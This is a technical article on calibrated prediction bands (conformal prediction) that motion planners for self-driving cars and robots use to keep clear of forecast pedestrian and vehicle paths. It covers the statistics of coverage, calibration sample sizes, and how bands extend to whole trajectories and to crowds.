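# Calibrated prediction bands in motion planning for autonomous vehicles and robots

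## Forecasting other road users and planning around them

A calibrated prediction band is a region that planning software draws around the forecast path of a moving person or vehicle. To set its width, engineers run the forecasting program on recorded journeys it was not trained on and measure how far each forecast missed. They then make the band wide enough that the true path should stay inside it with a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent. A delivery robot or self-driving car plans a route that stays out of the band. Roboticists have worked on the idea since about 2020 because it quantifies a kind of safety that had mostly rested on rules of thumb or strong assumptions about how people move. How well the chosen probability reflects the safety of someone crossing the road depends on assumptions about the recorded data, the planner and the way people behave around machines.

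Here, the robot is the machine doing the planning, including a self-driving car. An agent is any other road user or person whose path the robot has to forecast and cannot control.

### From sensors to steering

In *Set-Based Prediction of Pedestrians in Urban Environments Considering Formalized Traffic Rules* (2018), Koschi, Pek and colleagues simulated a car approaching a junction at 13.8 metres per second, about 50 kilometres an hour. A pedestrian is walking towards the crossing at 1.35 metres per second, although the pedestrian light is red. Under the researchers' assumption about how quickly people slow down, the pedestrian is already too close to the road to stop in time, so the car's software has to plan for a crossing that the traffic rules forbid.

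Perception first turns readings from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) into a list of agents, each with a position, speed and heading. The list contains errors. In street recordings that Koschi and colleagues used to check their method, a pedestrian's position was uncertain by 0.19 to 0.96 metres and their speed by 0.21 to 1.5 metres per second. The largest speed uncertainty is greater than the walking speed in the scene above. If the sensors miss a pedestrian, there is no forecast for that person and therefore no band.

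A trajectory predictor then takes each agent's recent positions and outputs its expected future positions. The planner uses these to choose a path and a speed for the robot, and a controller turns the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands. The whole sequence has to repeat quickly. Half a second later in the simulated scene, the pedestrian has stepped onto the crossing. A car still travelling at 13.8 metres per second can now avoid a collision only by swerving into the next lane, which another vehicle may occupy. If it had slowed to 12.5 metres per second while the pedestrian was still on the pavement, a reduction of less than 5 kilometres per hour, it could still brake in time.

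### What a trajectory predictor puts out

Y(k) is the agent's actual position k time steps from now, and Ŷ(k) is the forecast of that position. A basic predictor outputs one list of forecasts, Ŷ(1), …, Ŷ(H), where the planning horizon H is the number of steps the robot looks ahead.

The simplest predictor assumes that an agent will keep its present speed and direction. Koschi and Althoff, in *SPOT*, a paper on a traffic forecasting tool, say this may be enough for choosing a driving strategy but not for planning safely. Recent research favours neural networks. Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, used one that forecasts one step at a time. It treats each forecast as an observation when making the next, so an early error affects all later forecasts.

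Researchers score predictors by the average distance between forecast and true position over the whole horizon, and by the distance at the last step. *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (Abdel Madjid, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) lists results for the main public datasets. On KITTI, a collection of recorded drives, predictors get two seconds of history and forecast four seconds ahead. The leading entry is off by 0.74 metres on average and by 1.68 metres at the end. Conditions in use are harder, because developers train many of these models on error-free past tracks, whereas the tracks from a vehicle in traffic are noisy or incomplete. For pedestrian prediction, much of the earlier work also relied on datasets without traffic, a problem that Uhlemann, Zhou and colleagues (2024) set out to address with a benchmark of pedestrians in urban traffic.

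The main difficulty with forecasting a single path is that the same past can lead to several futures, which a more accurate network would not change. Abdel Madjid and colleagues give the example of a car in a lane marked for both straight on and left. Until the driver signals or begins to turn, both are equally plausible. Similarly, a pedestrian who walks up to a red light with room to stop might stop or cross. Stopping at the kerb may be the best single forecast, but it leaves out the future that matters to the planner, in which the pedestrian crosses. A forecast that averages the two would have the pedestrian linger a metre into the road, which will probably not happen.

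Many predictors therefore output several paths, each with a probability. Others output a manoeuvre, such as a lane change, or a grid of the road with a probability that each cell will be occupied. These formats carry more information, but the same network produces both the paths and their probabilities, and nothing in the format ensures that a path marked "10 per cent" is followed one time in ten. A common way of scoring multi-path predictors also makes them look better than they are, because it counts only the path that turned out closest to the truth, which cannot be identified at planning time.

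A calibrated band needs an explicit forecast to compare with what happened, so it fits more naturally in a system with a separate prediction component. Abdel Madjid and colleagues write that Waymo keeps perception, prediction and planning as separate components that its engineers can test one by one, while Tesla's prediction algorithm is a single model that works directly from camera images. They add that it is hard to determine which algorithms Waymo runs on the road.

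### Planning as a loop

The planner in most of the work on calibrated bands uses model predictive control, or MPC. At each moment it solves an optimisation problem. It searches for the sequence of steering and acceleration commands over the next H steps that gives the lowest cost, where cost might mean distance from the goal or energy spent. The sequence has to respect the robot's mechanics: a car cannot move sideways. It also has to keep the robot's planned position, x(k), far enough from each agent's forecast position:

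|x(k) − Ŷ(k)| ≥ d, for k = 1, …, H.

The robot carries out only the first command. Then it observes where everyone is, makes new forecasts, and solves the problem again.

In one simulation by Lindemann and colleagues, a car crosses a junction with four pedestrians on it. The software plans five seconds ahead but replans every half second, so the car follows only the first half second of each plan. Planning further ahead keeps the car from getting into a position it cannot get out of, and replanning replaces old forecasts with new ones before the car has to act on them. In a second simulation, with a small robot and three pedestrians, the same researchers compared replanning with following a single plan made at the start. Over 500 test cases, the average cost was 414 with the single plan and 367.1 with replanning.

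Replanning may come too late to help if the forecast was badly wrong. A car that moves at 13.8 metres per second and replans twice a second travels almost seven metres between plans. The distance d therefore has to cover the error in the forecast as well as the physical size of the robot and the agent. The methods below differ in how they set d.

### Three older allowances for forecast error

The simplest way to allow for forecast error is to add a fixed safety margin, perhaps a metre, to every distance. This takes little computation and is easy to explain. But forecasts get worse with time, so a fixed margin tends to be too large half a second ahead or too small five seconds ahead. It also doesn't correspond to any stated probability of a collision. *Chance-Constrained Sampling-Based MPC for Collision Avoidance in Uncertain Dynamic Environments* (2025) contrasts this fixed margin with one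 that changes with direction and with the current uncertainty.

That second kind of margin usually rests on a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. The predictor or a tracking filter supplies a mean position and a spread for each future step, and the planner keeps the probability of collision below a limit δ. In two dimensions, this amounts to keeping the robot out of an ellipse around the forecast position. For a pedestrian, the ellipse can be longer in the walking direction than across it. The limit has to be above zero because, as *Probabilistic Collision Constraint for Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments* (2021) points out, a Gaussian gives every spot in the environment some probability of containing the obstacle.

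A single bell curve has only one peak, so it fits poorly when a pedestrian has two likely futures, such as waiting or crossing. Some methods, such as *Exact and Bounded Collision Probability for Motion Planning under Gaussian Uncertainty* (2021), also make the simplifying assumption that the collision probability at each step is independent of the step before. But a pedestrian who has strayed from the forecast at one moment has probably not returned to it a fraction of a second later.

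Dropping the assumption that errors are Gaussian, while keeping the rest of the method, makes the planner leave much more room. *Collision Avoidance for Dynamic Obstacles with Uncertain Predictions using Model Predictive Control* (2022) gives formulas for both cases. For a single requirement with δ = 0.05, the planner must leave 1.64 standard deviations of room if the error is Gaussian. If it has only the mean and variance and must allow for every distribution that shares them, it must leave √((1 − δ)/δ), or 4.36, standard deviations. A plan has one requirement for each agent at each step, and the planner has to divide δ among them. With 80 equal shares, the two figures rise to 3.2 and 40. If the standard deviation is 30 centimetres, the required clearance is about one metre in the Gaussian case and twelve metres in the other.

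A reachable set contains every position an agent could physically reach by a given time, under stated limits on speed and acceleration, without assigning probabilities to those positions. By default, Koschi and colleagues limit a pedestrian to 2 metres per second and 0.6 metres per second squared. Under the acceleration limit alone, and ignoring measurement error, the pedestrian in their scene could after two seconds be anywhere within 1.2 metres of the point that a steady walk would reach. This radius grows with the square of time until the speed limit starts to restrict it. The researchers then shrink the set by assuming that pedestrians follow traffic rules about staying off the road, and drop each rule as soon as a pedestrian breaks it or can no longer stop in time to obey it. A pedestrian walking at 1.35 metres per second and slowing at 0.6 metres per second squared needs about 1.5 metres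 to stop. In tests on recordings of 11 pedestrians, and of 389 more in a Zurich street, the sets built from the motion limits contained every true position.

That is a strong result under its assumptions. However, the first test covered only walking pedestrians, and people switch from walking to running at roughly 2 metres per second. The method raises its limits when it measures someone exceeding them, but this helps only from then on.

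The more common complaint is that the sets are too large. According to the CommonRoad web page for Koschi and Althoff's tool *SPOT*, dropping an assumption enlarges the set and leaves the vehicle less room to drive. In *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis of Pedestrians Using Behavior Modes*, Söderlund, Jiang and colleagues (2023) measured the problem at a junction in Tianjin, using recorded trajectories to compute sets nine seconds ahead. In three typical situations, the conventional sets covered on average about 650, 870 and 1,350 square metres, enough to hold up cars that the pedestrian would never come near. When they used only recordings of people with the same apparent intention, the set for a pedestrian about to cross straight ahead shrank to 64 square metres in the first situation, but the share of true positions inside the set fell from about 98 per cent to about 91.

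Reachable sets are still used. *SanDRA* (2025), a system in which a language model proposes driving decisions, uses most-likely forecasts to account for how vehicles interact and reachable sets to verify that the resulting plan is safe.

### The calibrated band as a fourth way

Like the fixed margin, a calibrated band is a distance added to d. Like the Gaussian ellipse, it has a failure probability δ and can widen as the forecast reaches further ahead, but its size comes from a ranked list of past errors, with no assumption that they follow a bell curve. It works with any predictor, though a bad one gets a wide band. The band is sized to contain what pedestrians did in all but a share δ of recorded cases, whereas a reachable set is meant to contain everything a pedestrian could do. It therefore depends on the next pedestrian being like the recorded ones.

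The statistical method behind it, conformal prediction, is older than its use in robotics. Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and Vladimir Vapnik published the first version in 1998. In 2002 Harris Papadopoulos, Vovk, Gammerman and Kostas Proedrou proposed the variant now called split conformal prediction, which measures a trained model's errors on data set aside for that purpose, without retraining the model. This made conformal prediction practical for models that are slow to train, especially neural networks.

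Chen, Rosolia and colleagues brought conformal prediction into motion planning in *Reactive motion planning with probabilistic safety guarantees* (2020), though in a supporting role. They derived 17 typical manoeuvres from more than 140,000 three-second stretches of driving on a US highway, and trained a network to mark which of the 17 a nearby driver might carry out. They then used a separate batch of data to loosen the network's thresholds until it marked every manoeuvre that had occurred in that batch. Conformal prediction was one of three ways they found to attach a guarantee to this adjustment, but they left it to the supplement and reported results for a simpler procedure that performed about as well. With 63,786 examples for the adjustment, they could say with 99 per cent confidence that the network would miss the true manoeuvre less than 0.039 per cent of the time. On fresh data it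 missed 0.016 per cent of the time. They thought this still too high for real driving, but pointed out that an unforeseen manoeuvre need not end in a crash and that the relation between the two needed further research.

Lindemann and colleagues first circulated their version in 2022. They draw a circle around each forecast position, which can come from any predictor, and include the circle's radius in the distance requirement of the MPC problem. They argue that the earlier method could not give a safety guarantee for the planner because it used a finite set of trajectories to represent all possible ones. Their method provides a safety guarantee for a whole run under certain conditions, including that pedestrians do not change their behaviour in response to the robot.

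Bands are still a small part of the field. *Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments* (Shen, Ou and colleagues, 2026) reviews 138 works, most of them from 2015 to 2025, and sorts them into five families: planners that grow a tree or network of sampled positions, planners that search a graph, MPC, machine learning, and a group of older local methods. The survey covers conformal prediction briefly in its MPC chapter, using the planner of Lindemann and colleagues as the example and mentioning a later use in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error. Conformal prediction also appears among the open problems. Learned planners adapt well but are hard to certify, so Shen and colleagues want future work to combine them with formal safety mechanisms such as conformal prediction, reachability analysis and limits on collision probability. New work continues to appear. *Time-aware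 Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (2025) presents two more planners, and *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies the method to groups of interacting agents.

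## What a calibrated band promises

The simplest case is one pedestrian at one future moment, such as two seconds ahead. The band is then a disc around the forecast position Ŷ, and the engineer only has to choose a radius C such that the pedestrian's actual position Y falls inside the disc with probability at least 1 − δ.

### Coverage, scores and exchangeability

Coverage is the probability that the true position falls inside the band, P(|Y − Ŷ| ≤ C). Researchers also use the word for the share of test cases in which the true position fell inside.

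A nonconformity score is a number that measures how badly a forecast matched what happened. The usual choice here is the distance between the true position Y and the forecast Ŷ, R = |Y − Ŷ|.

Exchangeability is the assumption that connects old errors to new ones. Let R₁, …, Rₙ be the scores of n recorded walks, and R₀ the still unknown score of the next pedestrian. The n + 1 scores are exchangeable if reordering them never changes their joint distribution, so that (R₀, R₁, …, Rₙ) has the same distribution as (R_σ(0), R_σ(1), …, R_σ(n)) for every reordering σ of the numbers 0 to n. Someone who saw the n + 1 scores without labels could then do no better than guess at random which one belonged to the new pedestrian.

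Independent draws from a single distribution meet this condition, but independence is not necessary. Walks picked at random without replacement from a finite archive are also exchangeable, even though each pick changes what is left for the next. The condition would probably fail if the recordings were made in summer and the car was driven in January.

### The procedure

Split conformal prediction takes five steps:

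1. Train the predictor on one set of recorded walks, then leave it unchanged.
2. Run it on n other walks, the calibration data, and compute the score of each forecast.
3. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest.
4. Take the score ranked p = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − δ)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. This score is the radius C. If p is larger than n, set C to infinity.
5. For each new pedestrian, draw a disc of radius C around the forecast.

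The calibration walks have to be separate from the training data because a trained network usually fits its own training examples better than new ones, so errors on the training data would give too small a radius. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) point out in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that this separation leaves less data for training, which can make the band wider. Their textbook also has an exercise on an easy mistake to make. If an engineer calibrates two predictors and keeps the one with the smaller errors on the calibration data, the guarantee no longer holds, because the same data were used both to choose the predictor and to measure its errors.

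Here are 19 invented errors, in metres and already sorted, for forecasts two seconds ahead:

0.08, 0.11, 0.15, 0.19, 0.22, 0.26, 0.29, 0.33, 0.36, 0.41, 0.45, 0.50, 0.56, 0.62, 0.71, 0.83, 0.97, 1.15, 2.10

For δ = 0.1, the rank is ⌈20 × 0.9⌉ = 18, so the radius is 1.15 metres. For δ = 0.05, the rank is ⌈20 × 0.95⌉ = 19, so the radius is the largest error, 2.10 metres. One bad forecast nearly doubles the radius. If that forecast had missed by 21 metres, the radius for δ = 0.05 would be 21 metres, but the radius for δ = 0.1 would still be 1.15 metres. The radius for δ = 0.1 therefore doesn't show how far outside the disc the pedestrian might be.

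### Why the ranking works

Suppose first that no two scores are equal. If we sort the new pedestrian's score R₀ together with the n calibration scores, R₀ is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places because the scores are exchangeable. The probability that it is among the p smallest is therefore p/(n + 1).

It remains to show that this is the same event as R₀ ≤ C, where C is the p-th smallest of the calibration scores alone. If R₀ is below C, at most p − 1 calibration scores are smaller than R₀, so R₀ is among the p smallest of the whole list. If R₀ is above C, at least p calibration scores are smaller, so it is not. Hence

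P(R₀ ≤ C) = p/(n + 1) = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − δ)⌉/(n + 1) ≥ 1 − δ.

In the example, the twentieth error is equally likely to land in any of 20 places, and 18 of them lie inside the smaller disc, so the probability that the error falls inside it is 90 per cent. Ties can only raise this probability. Without ties, rounding up adds less than 1/(n + 1) to it, so the disc is hardly larger than it has to be for the given predictor and score.

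The proof requires no assumptions about pedestrians, neural networks or the shape of the error distribution. *Conformal Tradeoffs* (2026) describes coverage as depending only on rank. This explains why the method works with any predictor and why it gives so little information about the size of the errors.

The "+ 1" in the formula stands for the new pedestrian, and not every planner includes it. Huang, Ji and colleagues (2025) prove the result with the correct rank in *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation*, but their planner uses ⌈n(1 − δ)⌉. With 1,000 errors and δ = 0.1, the omission makes almost no difference, since coverage is 900/1001, or 89.9 per cent. With ten errors, coverage would be 9/11, or 82 per cent.

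### How many recordings are enough

If there are only 18 errors instead of 19 and δ is still 0.05, the required rank is ⌈19 × 0.95⌉ = ⌈18.05⌉ = 19, which is more than the number of errors. Using the largest error as the radius would give a coverage of 18/19, or 94.7 per cent, just below the 95 per cent target. Without further assumptions, only an infinite radius is sure to meet the target, and that would leave the robot no free space to move through.

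A finite radius requires the rank to be no larger than n:

(n + 1)(1 − δ) ≤ n, so 1 ≤ δ(n + 1), so n ≥ 1/δ − 1.

*Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the method for autonomous systems, gives the same bound in the form (1 − δ)/δ. The bound is 19 recordings for δ = 0.05, 99 for δ = 0.01 and 999,999 for one miss in a million. These figures are for a single disc, and a band that must hold for several time steps or several people at once can need many more.

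It is also better to collect more than the minimum number of recordings. With exactly 1/δ − 1 recordings, the radius is always the largest error in the file, so a single unusual recording or tracking fault can set the size of every disc the robot draws.

### Luck in the calibration data

The probability 1 − δ is an average over both the next pedestrian and the walks that happened to be in the calibration data. Imagine 100 companies that use the same predictor in the same city, each with its own 19 recorded walks. Some will record mostly predictable people and get a radius that is too small. Others will record a few erratic people and get a disc larger than they need. On average the discs cover 90 per cent of new pedestrians, but a customer buys a robot from only one of the companies. That robot's coverage depends on which walks the company recorded, and after calibration it is fixed for as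 long as the radius and the pedestrian population stay the same.

Vladimir Vovk worked out how much this realised coverage varies in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012). If the scores are independent draws from one continuous distribution, realised coverage follows a Beta distribution, a standard family of distributions for quantities between 0 and 1:

realised coverage ~ Beta(n + 1 − m, m), where m = ⌊(n + 1)δ⌋,

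and the brackets now mean rounding down. To see why, replace each score by its percentile in the true distribution of scores. The percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the realised coverage is the p-th smallest of n such numbers, which is known to follow this distribution. Exchangeability alone is not enough for this result, as Angelopoulos and colleagues stress. It secures the average but does not keep individual systems close to it.

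For the 19 errors and δ = 0.1, the distribution is Beta(18, 2). Its mean is 90 per cent, as the proof requires, but 42 per cent of systems calibrated this way would cover less than 90 per cent of pedestrians, and about 8 per cent would cover less than 80 per cent. The standard deviation is roughly √(δ(1 − δ)/(n + 2)), or 6.5 percentage points, and halving it takes about four times as much data. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, suggest about 1,000 calibration cases for most purposes. With that many cases and δ = 0.1, realised coverage is typically between 88 and 92 per cent.

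When δ is small, even a spread that looks narrow can matter. With δ = 0.01 and the minimum of 99 recordings, the installed system has a 14 per cent chance of missing more than twice as often as the designer intended. With 999 recordings, the chance falls to about half a per cent. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) explains more generally that the usual guarantee controls only the mean of the Beta distribution, while the lower tail determines how often a calibration sample gives low coverage.

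A designer who wants protection against an unlucky calibration sample can set the radius from a higher-ranked error. Let β be the accepted chance that realised coverage falls below 1 − δ. A formula in the survey by Lindemann and colleagues replaces 1 − δ in the ranking rule with 1 − δ + √(ln(1/β)/(2n)). For n = 1,000, δ = 0.1 and β = 0.05, the radius becomes the 940th smallest error instead of the 901st. Working directly from the Beta distribution is less conservative and gives the 916th. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) uses the Beta distribution to find how many calibration cases are needed for a chosen β.

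Coverage measured on a finite test set varies more than the Beta distribution implies, because the test cases are also a sample. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) gives the exact distribution, which is a Beta-Binomial. With 1,000 calibration cases, δ = 0.1 and 100 test cases, a measured coverage between about 84 and 96 per cent would be unsurprising.

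In their survey, Lindemann and colleagues checked average coverage using a simulated robot that has to visit two places it knows only through noisy sensors. The score was the larger of the two sensor errors, and the target coverage was 95 per cent. For each of three calibration sample sizes, they drew new calibration data and a new test case 500 times. Coverage was 96.3 per cent with 100 calibration cases, 94.7 with 500 and 95.7 with 1,000. The expected standard error with 500 repeats is about one percentage point, so the 94.7 figure does not contradict the theory. A larger calibration sample makes coverage depend less on which cases happen to be drawn, but that benefit doesn't appear in these averages because the calibration data were redrawn for every repeat.

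### Three regions that look similar

On a planner's map, a calibrated disc can look just like a Gaussian confidence ellipse, a Bayesian credible region or a reachable set. They differ in the assumptions needed for the stated probability to hold.

A Gaussian ellipse contains 95 per cent of true positions if the errors follow a bell curve with the stated centre and spread. A circular bell curve centred on the forecast and fitted to the 19 invented errors has a 95 per cent radius of 1.24 metres, against 2.10 for the calibrated disc. According to the fitted curve, an error of 2.10 metres or more should happen about once in 5,600 forecasts, but it happened once in these 19. More data would not necessarily help, because, as Angelopoulos and Bates note, a fitted spread can stay unreliable even with unlimited data if the true distribution is not Gaussian. One practical advantage of the bell curve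 is that its assumed shape allows it to give a 99 per cent radius of 1.53 metres from these 19 errors, whereas the calibrated radius would be infinite.

A Bayesian forecaster starts with probabilities for what a pedestrian may intend, updates them as the pedestrian moves, and draws a region that holds, say, 90 per cent of the resulting probability. That region is a claim about this pedestrian, given everything observed so far. A calibrated band supports only the weaker claim that the procedure that produced it succeeds for 90 per cent of pedestrians on average. Coverage among those who step off the kerb while looking at a phone could be much lower. The Bayesian claim depends on the starting probabilities and the model of behaviour being right, and Angelopoulos and Bates think many of the assumptions involved are wrong or impossible to verify. They suggest combining the two methods by using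 the Bayesian model's probability density to define the score. The resulting band keeps its coverage when the model is wrong and, under certain technical conditions, has the smallest average size of any conformal band with the same coverage.

If even one pedestrian ends up outside a reachable set, one of the set's assumptions or measurements was wrong. A calibrated band is expected to miss a share δ of pedestrians, so a single miss doesn't show that anything was wrong. The band can also be larger than the reachable set. If the 19 invented forecasts had assumed a steady walk, the 2.10-metre error would exceed the 1.2 metres that the acceleration limit of Koschi and colleagues allows after two seconds, perhaps because someone broke into a run. The calibrated disc for δ = 0.05 is larger because it covers that error.

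A set's name does not reliably indicate what guarantee it carries. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* applies conformal calibration to what it calls reachable sets, and these have a failure probability like any other calibrated band.

### A calibrated band can be useless

Suppose another predictor made each of the 19 errors ten times as large. Their order would be the same, so the proof would still apply and the 18th smallest error would still give 90 per cent coverage. But the radius would be 11.5 metres. A disc 23 metres across would block most streets, and a delivery robot that had to stay out of it would wait at the kerb.

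Even a program that uses no sensor data has 90 per cent coverage if it randomly draws a disc around the whole city nine times out of ten and no disc otherwise. Coverage is therefore no basis for choosing between predictors. Engineers have to compare the size of the bands at the same δ, and ideally also check whether the bands are small when the forecast is easy and large when it is hard.

Even with a good predictor, a disc of constant radius cannot adjust to how hard each pedestrian is to predict. Angelopoulos and colleagues call the choice of score the most important decision in using the method. One common alternative divides each error by the predictor's own uncertainty estimate. Calibration then produces a multiplier for that estimate, so the disc is larger for pedestrians whose predicted motion is more uncertain. If the estimates are poor, the band may be too large for some pedestrians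 and too small for others, but its average coverage still holds.

Another score, from an exercise in the same textbook, suits a pedestrian at a red light who may either wait or cross. The predictor gives two forecasts, and the score is the distance from the true position to the nearer one. The band is then two discs of equal radius, one at the kerb and one on the road. Counting only the nearer forecast would make a predictor look too good in an accuracy ranking, but it is fair here because the planner has to stay out of both discs. When the radius is small, there is free space between them, but as it grows they merge, and the robot has to treat the whole stretch from the kerb to the crossing as occupied.

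## One band for a whole path and for several people

A planner needs a disc for every future step it considers, because a single miss can be enough for a collision. Suppose an engineer calibrates 20 discs separately, one for each step of a run with T = 20, and each contains 95 per cent of pedestrians. The share of pedestrians who stay inside all 20 can be far below 95 per cent. If the same 5 per cent missed every disc, the share would be 95 per cent. If misses at different steps were independent, it would be 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. If a different 5 per cent missed the disc at each step, everyone would miss once and the share would be zero. The engineer can't tell which of these cases applies from the coverage at individual steps.

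Some recent papers calibrate each step separately and acknowledge that the guarantee does not cover the whole horizon. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) uses 49,787 vehicle trajectories from nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives, and describes the resulting radii as showing the physical scale of a margin rather than a guarantee over the horizon. *Safe-Ballbot* (2026), on a planner for a robot that balances on a ball, also gives a guarantee for each step only, and notes that larger radii can provide one for the whole horizon.

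### Splitting the failure probability

The simplest repair is to allow each disc a failure probability of only δ/T. It relies on Boole's inequality, which says that the probability of at least one of several events is no larger than the sum of their probabilities. If Aₖ is the event that the pedestrian is outside the disc at step k, then

P(A₁ or … or A_T) ≤ P(A₁) + … + P(A_T) ≤ T × δ/T = δ.

Lindemann and colleagues use this proof for their planner. It holds regardless of how the errors at different steps are related. With δ = 0.05 and T = 20, each disc may miss one pedestrian in 400 (δ/T = 0.0025), so the minimum number of calibration trajectories rises from 19 to 1/0.0025 − 1 = 399.

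The sum counts a pedestrian once for every disc they leave. If someone stops at step 5 when the forecast has them walking on, they will probably be outside most of the later discs too, and the sum can count this one failed path 16 times. The true failure probability is then well below δ, and the discs are wider than they need to be. If misses were independent, the split would make the discs barely wider than necessary, since the probability of staying inside all 20 would be 0.9975²⁰, or 95.1 per cent.

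How much the discs widen depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. If the errors follow a circular bell curve, cutting the miss rate from 5 per cent to 0.25 per cent makes the radius 41 per cent larger and doubles the area. The increase is greater when very large errors are more common than that. Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*, compared forecasts of simulated pedestrians with those of a simulated fighter jet's altitude. The pedestrian errors had the longer tail, and avoiding the split made a bigger difference for them.

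### One score for the whole path

Cleaveland and colleagues avoid the sum by reducing each recorded walk to a single number before ranking. If eₖ = |Y(k) − Ŷ(k)| is the error at step k, the score is the largest weighted error along the path:

R = max(α₁e₁, α₂e₂, …, α_T e_T).

Ranking the scores as before then gives a number C that the next pedestrian's score will not exceed with probability at least 1 − δ. The largest weighted error is at most C exactly when all of them are, so with the same probability the pedestrian is within C/αₖ of the forecast at every step k. For δ = 0.05, this again requires at least 19 walks, plus any needed to choose the weights.

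With equal weights, all the discs would have the same radius. Errors usually grow with time, so the last step would determine that radius, and the disc for the next fraction of a second would be much too large. Later steps therefore need smaller weights. Cleaveland and colleagues set aside part of the calibration data and search for the weights that minimise the (1 − δ) quantile of the scores, the value that a fraction 1 − δ of them do not exceed. The weights must add up to one, because otherwise the search would set them all to zero. They prove that every optimal weight is positive as long as no recorded error is exactly zero, so every disc has a finite radius.

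This search is slow if the software has to record which step produced the maximum in each walk's score. Cleaveland and colleagues only require each score to be at least as large as every weighted error, and prove that this leaves the optimal value unchanged. This relaxation reduced the average computing time from 0.525 to 0.207 seconds.

They tested the method on 1,291 simulated walks, with forecasts at 20 steps over 2.5 seconds and δ = 0.05. They used 50 of the 646 calibration walks to choose the weights. In one run, the weights fell from 0.211 at the first step to 0.0118 at the last, so the last disc had about 18 times the radius of the first. Over 100 random divisions of the data, the discs contained the whole walk an average of 95.6 per cent of the time. With the δ/T split, they did so 99.45 per cent of the time, so the split used only about a ninth of the permitted failure probability,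 and its discs were significantly larger. The small number of walks put the split at a disadvantage, because with 646 or fewer, a failure probability of 0.0025 per step selects the largest error at each step, and a few extreme walks then set the size of the discs.

The weights and C have to be chosen using separate data, for the same reason that an engineer can't use one set of errors both to pick a predictor and to calibrate it. In the fighter jet example, using 400 of the 1,000 calibration trajectories for the weights instead of 100 made the band slightly narrower. But it left fewer for finding C, and the standard deviation of coverage rose from 0.77 to 0.95 percentage points.

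Taking the weights from the training data can save calibration data. In *Recursively Feasible Shrinking-Horizon MPC in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction Guarantees*, Stamouli, Lindemann and Pappas (2024) divide each error by the largest training error for the same step. Their score also covers every forecast a replanning robot makes during the run. With T = 20, there are 20 forecast positions at the start, 19 one step later and so on, for a total of 210. In a simulation with three pedestrians and a 90 per cent target, 973 of 1,000 test trajectories stayed within all the regions, compared with 984 for the δ/T method.

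That is a small improvement, and the 973 is puzzlingly high. A single score calibrated on 610 trajectories should cover close to 900 of 1,000, and 973 is more than four standard deviations above that. The test trajectories may have been easier to forecast than the calibration ones, or the calculation may have differed from the published description. The result is therefore weak evidence of how much the single score saves.

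*Multi-Variable Conformal Prediction* (Lützow, Garatti and colleagues, 2026) chooses several parameters and calibrates them on the same data. The method repeatedly removes groups of extreme calibration cases and refits the region to the rest. It allows fewer removals when there are more parameters, to account for the extra freedom. In the paper's experiments, coverage varied less from one calibration sample to the next than with methods that divide the data, and in most settings the regions were smaller or about the same size. The minimum number of trajectories still depends on the number of parameters. For 20 separate radii and δ = 0.05, the formula requires at least 399, the same minimum as for the δ/T split.

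Copula methods model the dependence between steps directly. A copula is a function that joins the separate error distributions at each step into one joint distribution. An engineer can use it to find a radius for each step so that the errors at all steps stay within their radii with probability 1 − δ. One version, CopulaCPTS, uses part of its calibration data to estimate the separate distributions and the rest to calibrate the copula. Cleaveland and colleagues object that such methods either need a lot of extra calibration data or give guarantees that hold only on average over long horizons.

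### Several people at once

The split requires many more recorded scenes in a crowd. Ten people and 20 steps give 200 discs. If δ = 0.05, each disc has a failure probability of 0.00025, and the minimum rises to 3,999 scenes. A single score for the whole scene avoids this, but the engineer has to decide how to combine the errors of different people.

One way to combine the errors for several people is the norm, √(e₁² + … + e_N²), where eⱼ is now the error for person j at a given step and N is the number of people. The other is the largest single error, max(e₁, …, e_N), which Lindemann and colleagues suggest when a planner needs a region for each agent. A bound on the norm limits only the combined error, and one person might account for all of it, so the robot has to keep the full radius away from everybody.

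The two scores are identical for one person, but the gap between them widens quickly as the number of people increases. Suppose errors are independent between people and follow a circular bell curve with a standard deviation of 30 centimetres in each direction. The 95 per cent radius for one person is 0.73 metres. For four people, it is 0.89 metres with the largest error and 1.18 metres with the norm. For 100 people, it is 1.17 metres with the largest error and 4.59 metres with the norm, and the larger radius would block most pavements. The norm grows roughly with the square root of the number of people because it adds up ordinary errors as well as unusual ones.

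Because the band uses the largest error, one person who behaves erratically enlarges the disc around everyone else, and a big crowd is more likely to include such a person. The calibration scenes also need to contain about as many people as the new one, since the largest of 30 errors tends to exceed the largest of three. Stamouli and colleagues leave an extension to an arbitrary number of agents for future work.

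A scene-wide guarantee also depends on which people and moments the score includes. *Predictive Semantic Safety* (2026) fixes a list of objects and times in advance and treats a missing forecast as an infinite error, so a predictor cannot improve its score by leaving out difficult objects. The guarantee covers only the listed objects and times, not the moments between those times. If the time steps are an eighth of a second apart, a car moving at 13.8 metres per second travels 1.7 metres from one step to the next.

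### Circles, ellipses and separate regions

A circle allows for the same error in every direction, but a pedestrian's speed is often harder to forecast than their direction. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one metre along the path and 25 centimetres across it. A circle needs an area of about 12 square metres to contain 95 per cent of positions, whereas an ellipse needs less than five. To calibrate an ellipse, the engineer divides each error by the predictor's estimated spread in the direction of that error, which gives the Mahalanobis distance, and ranks these distances as usual.

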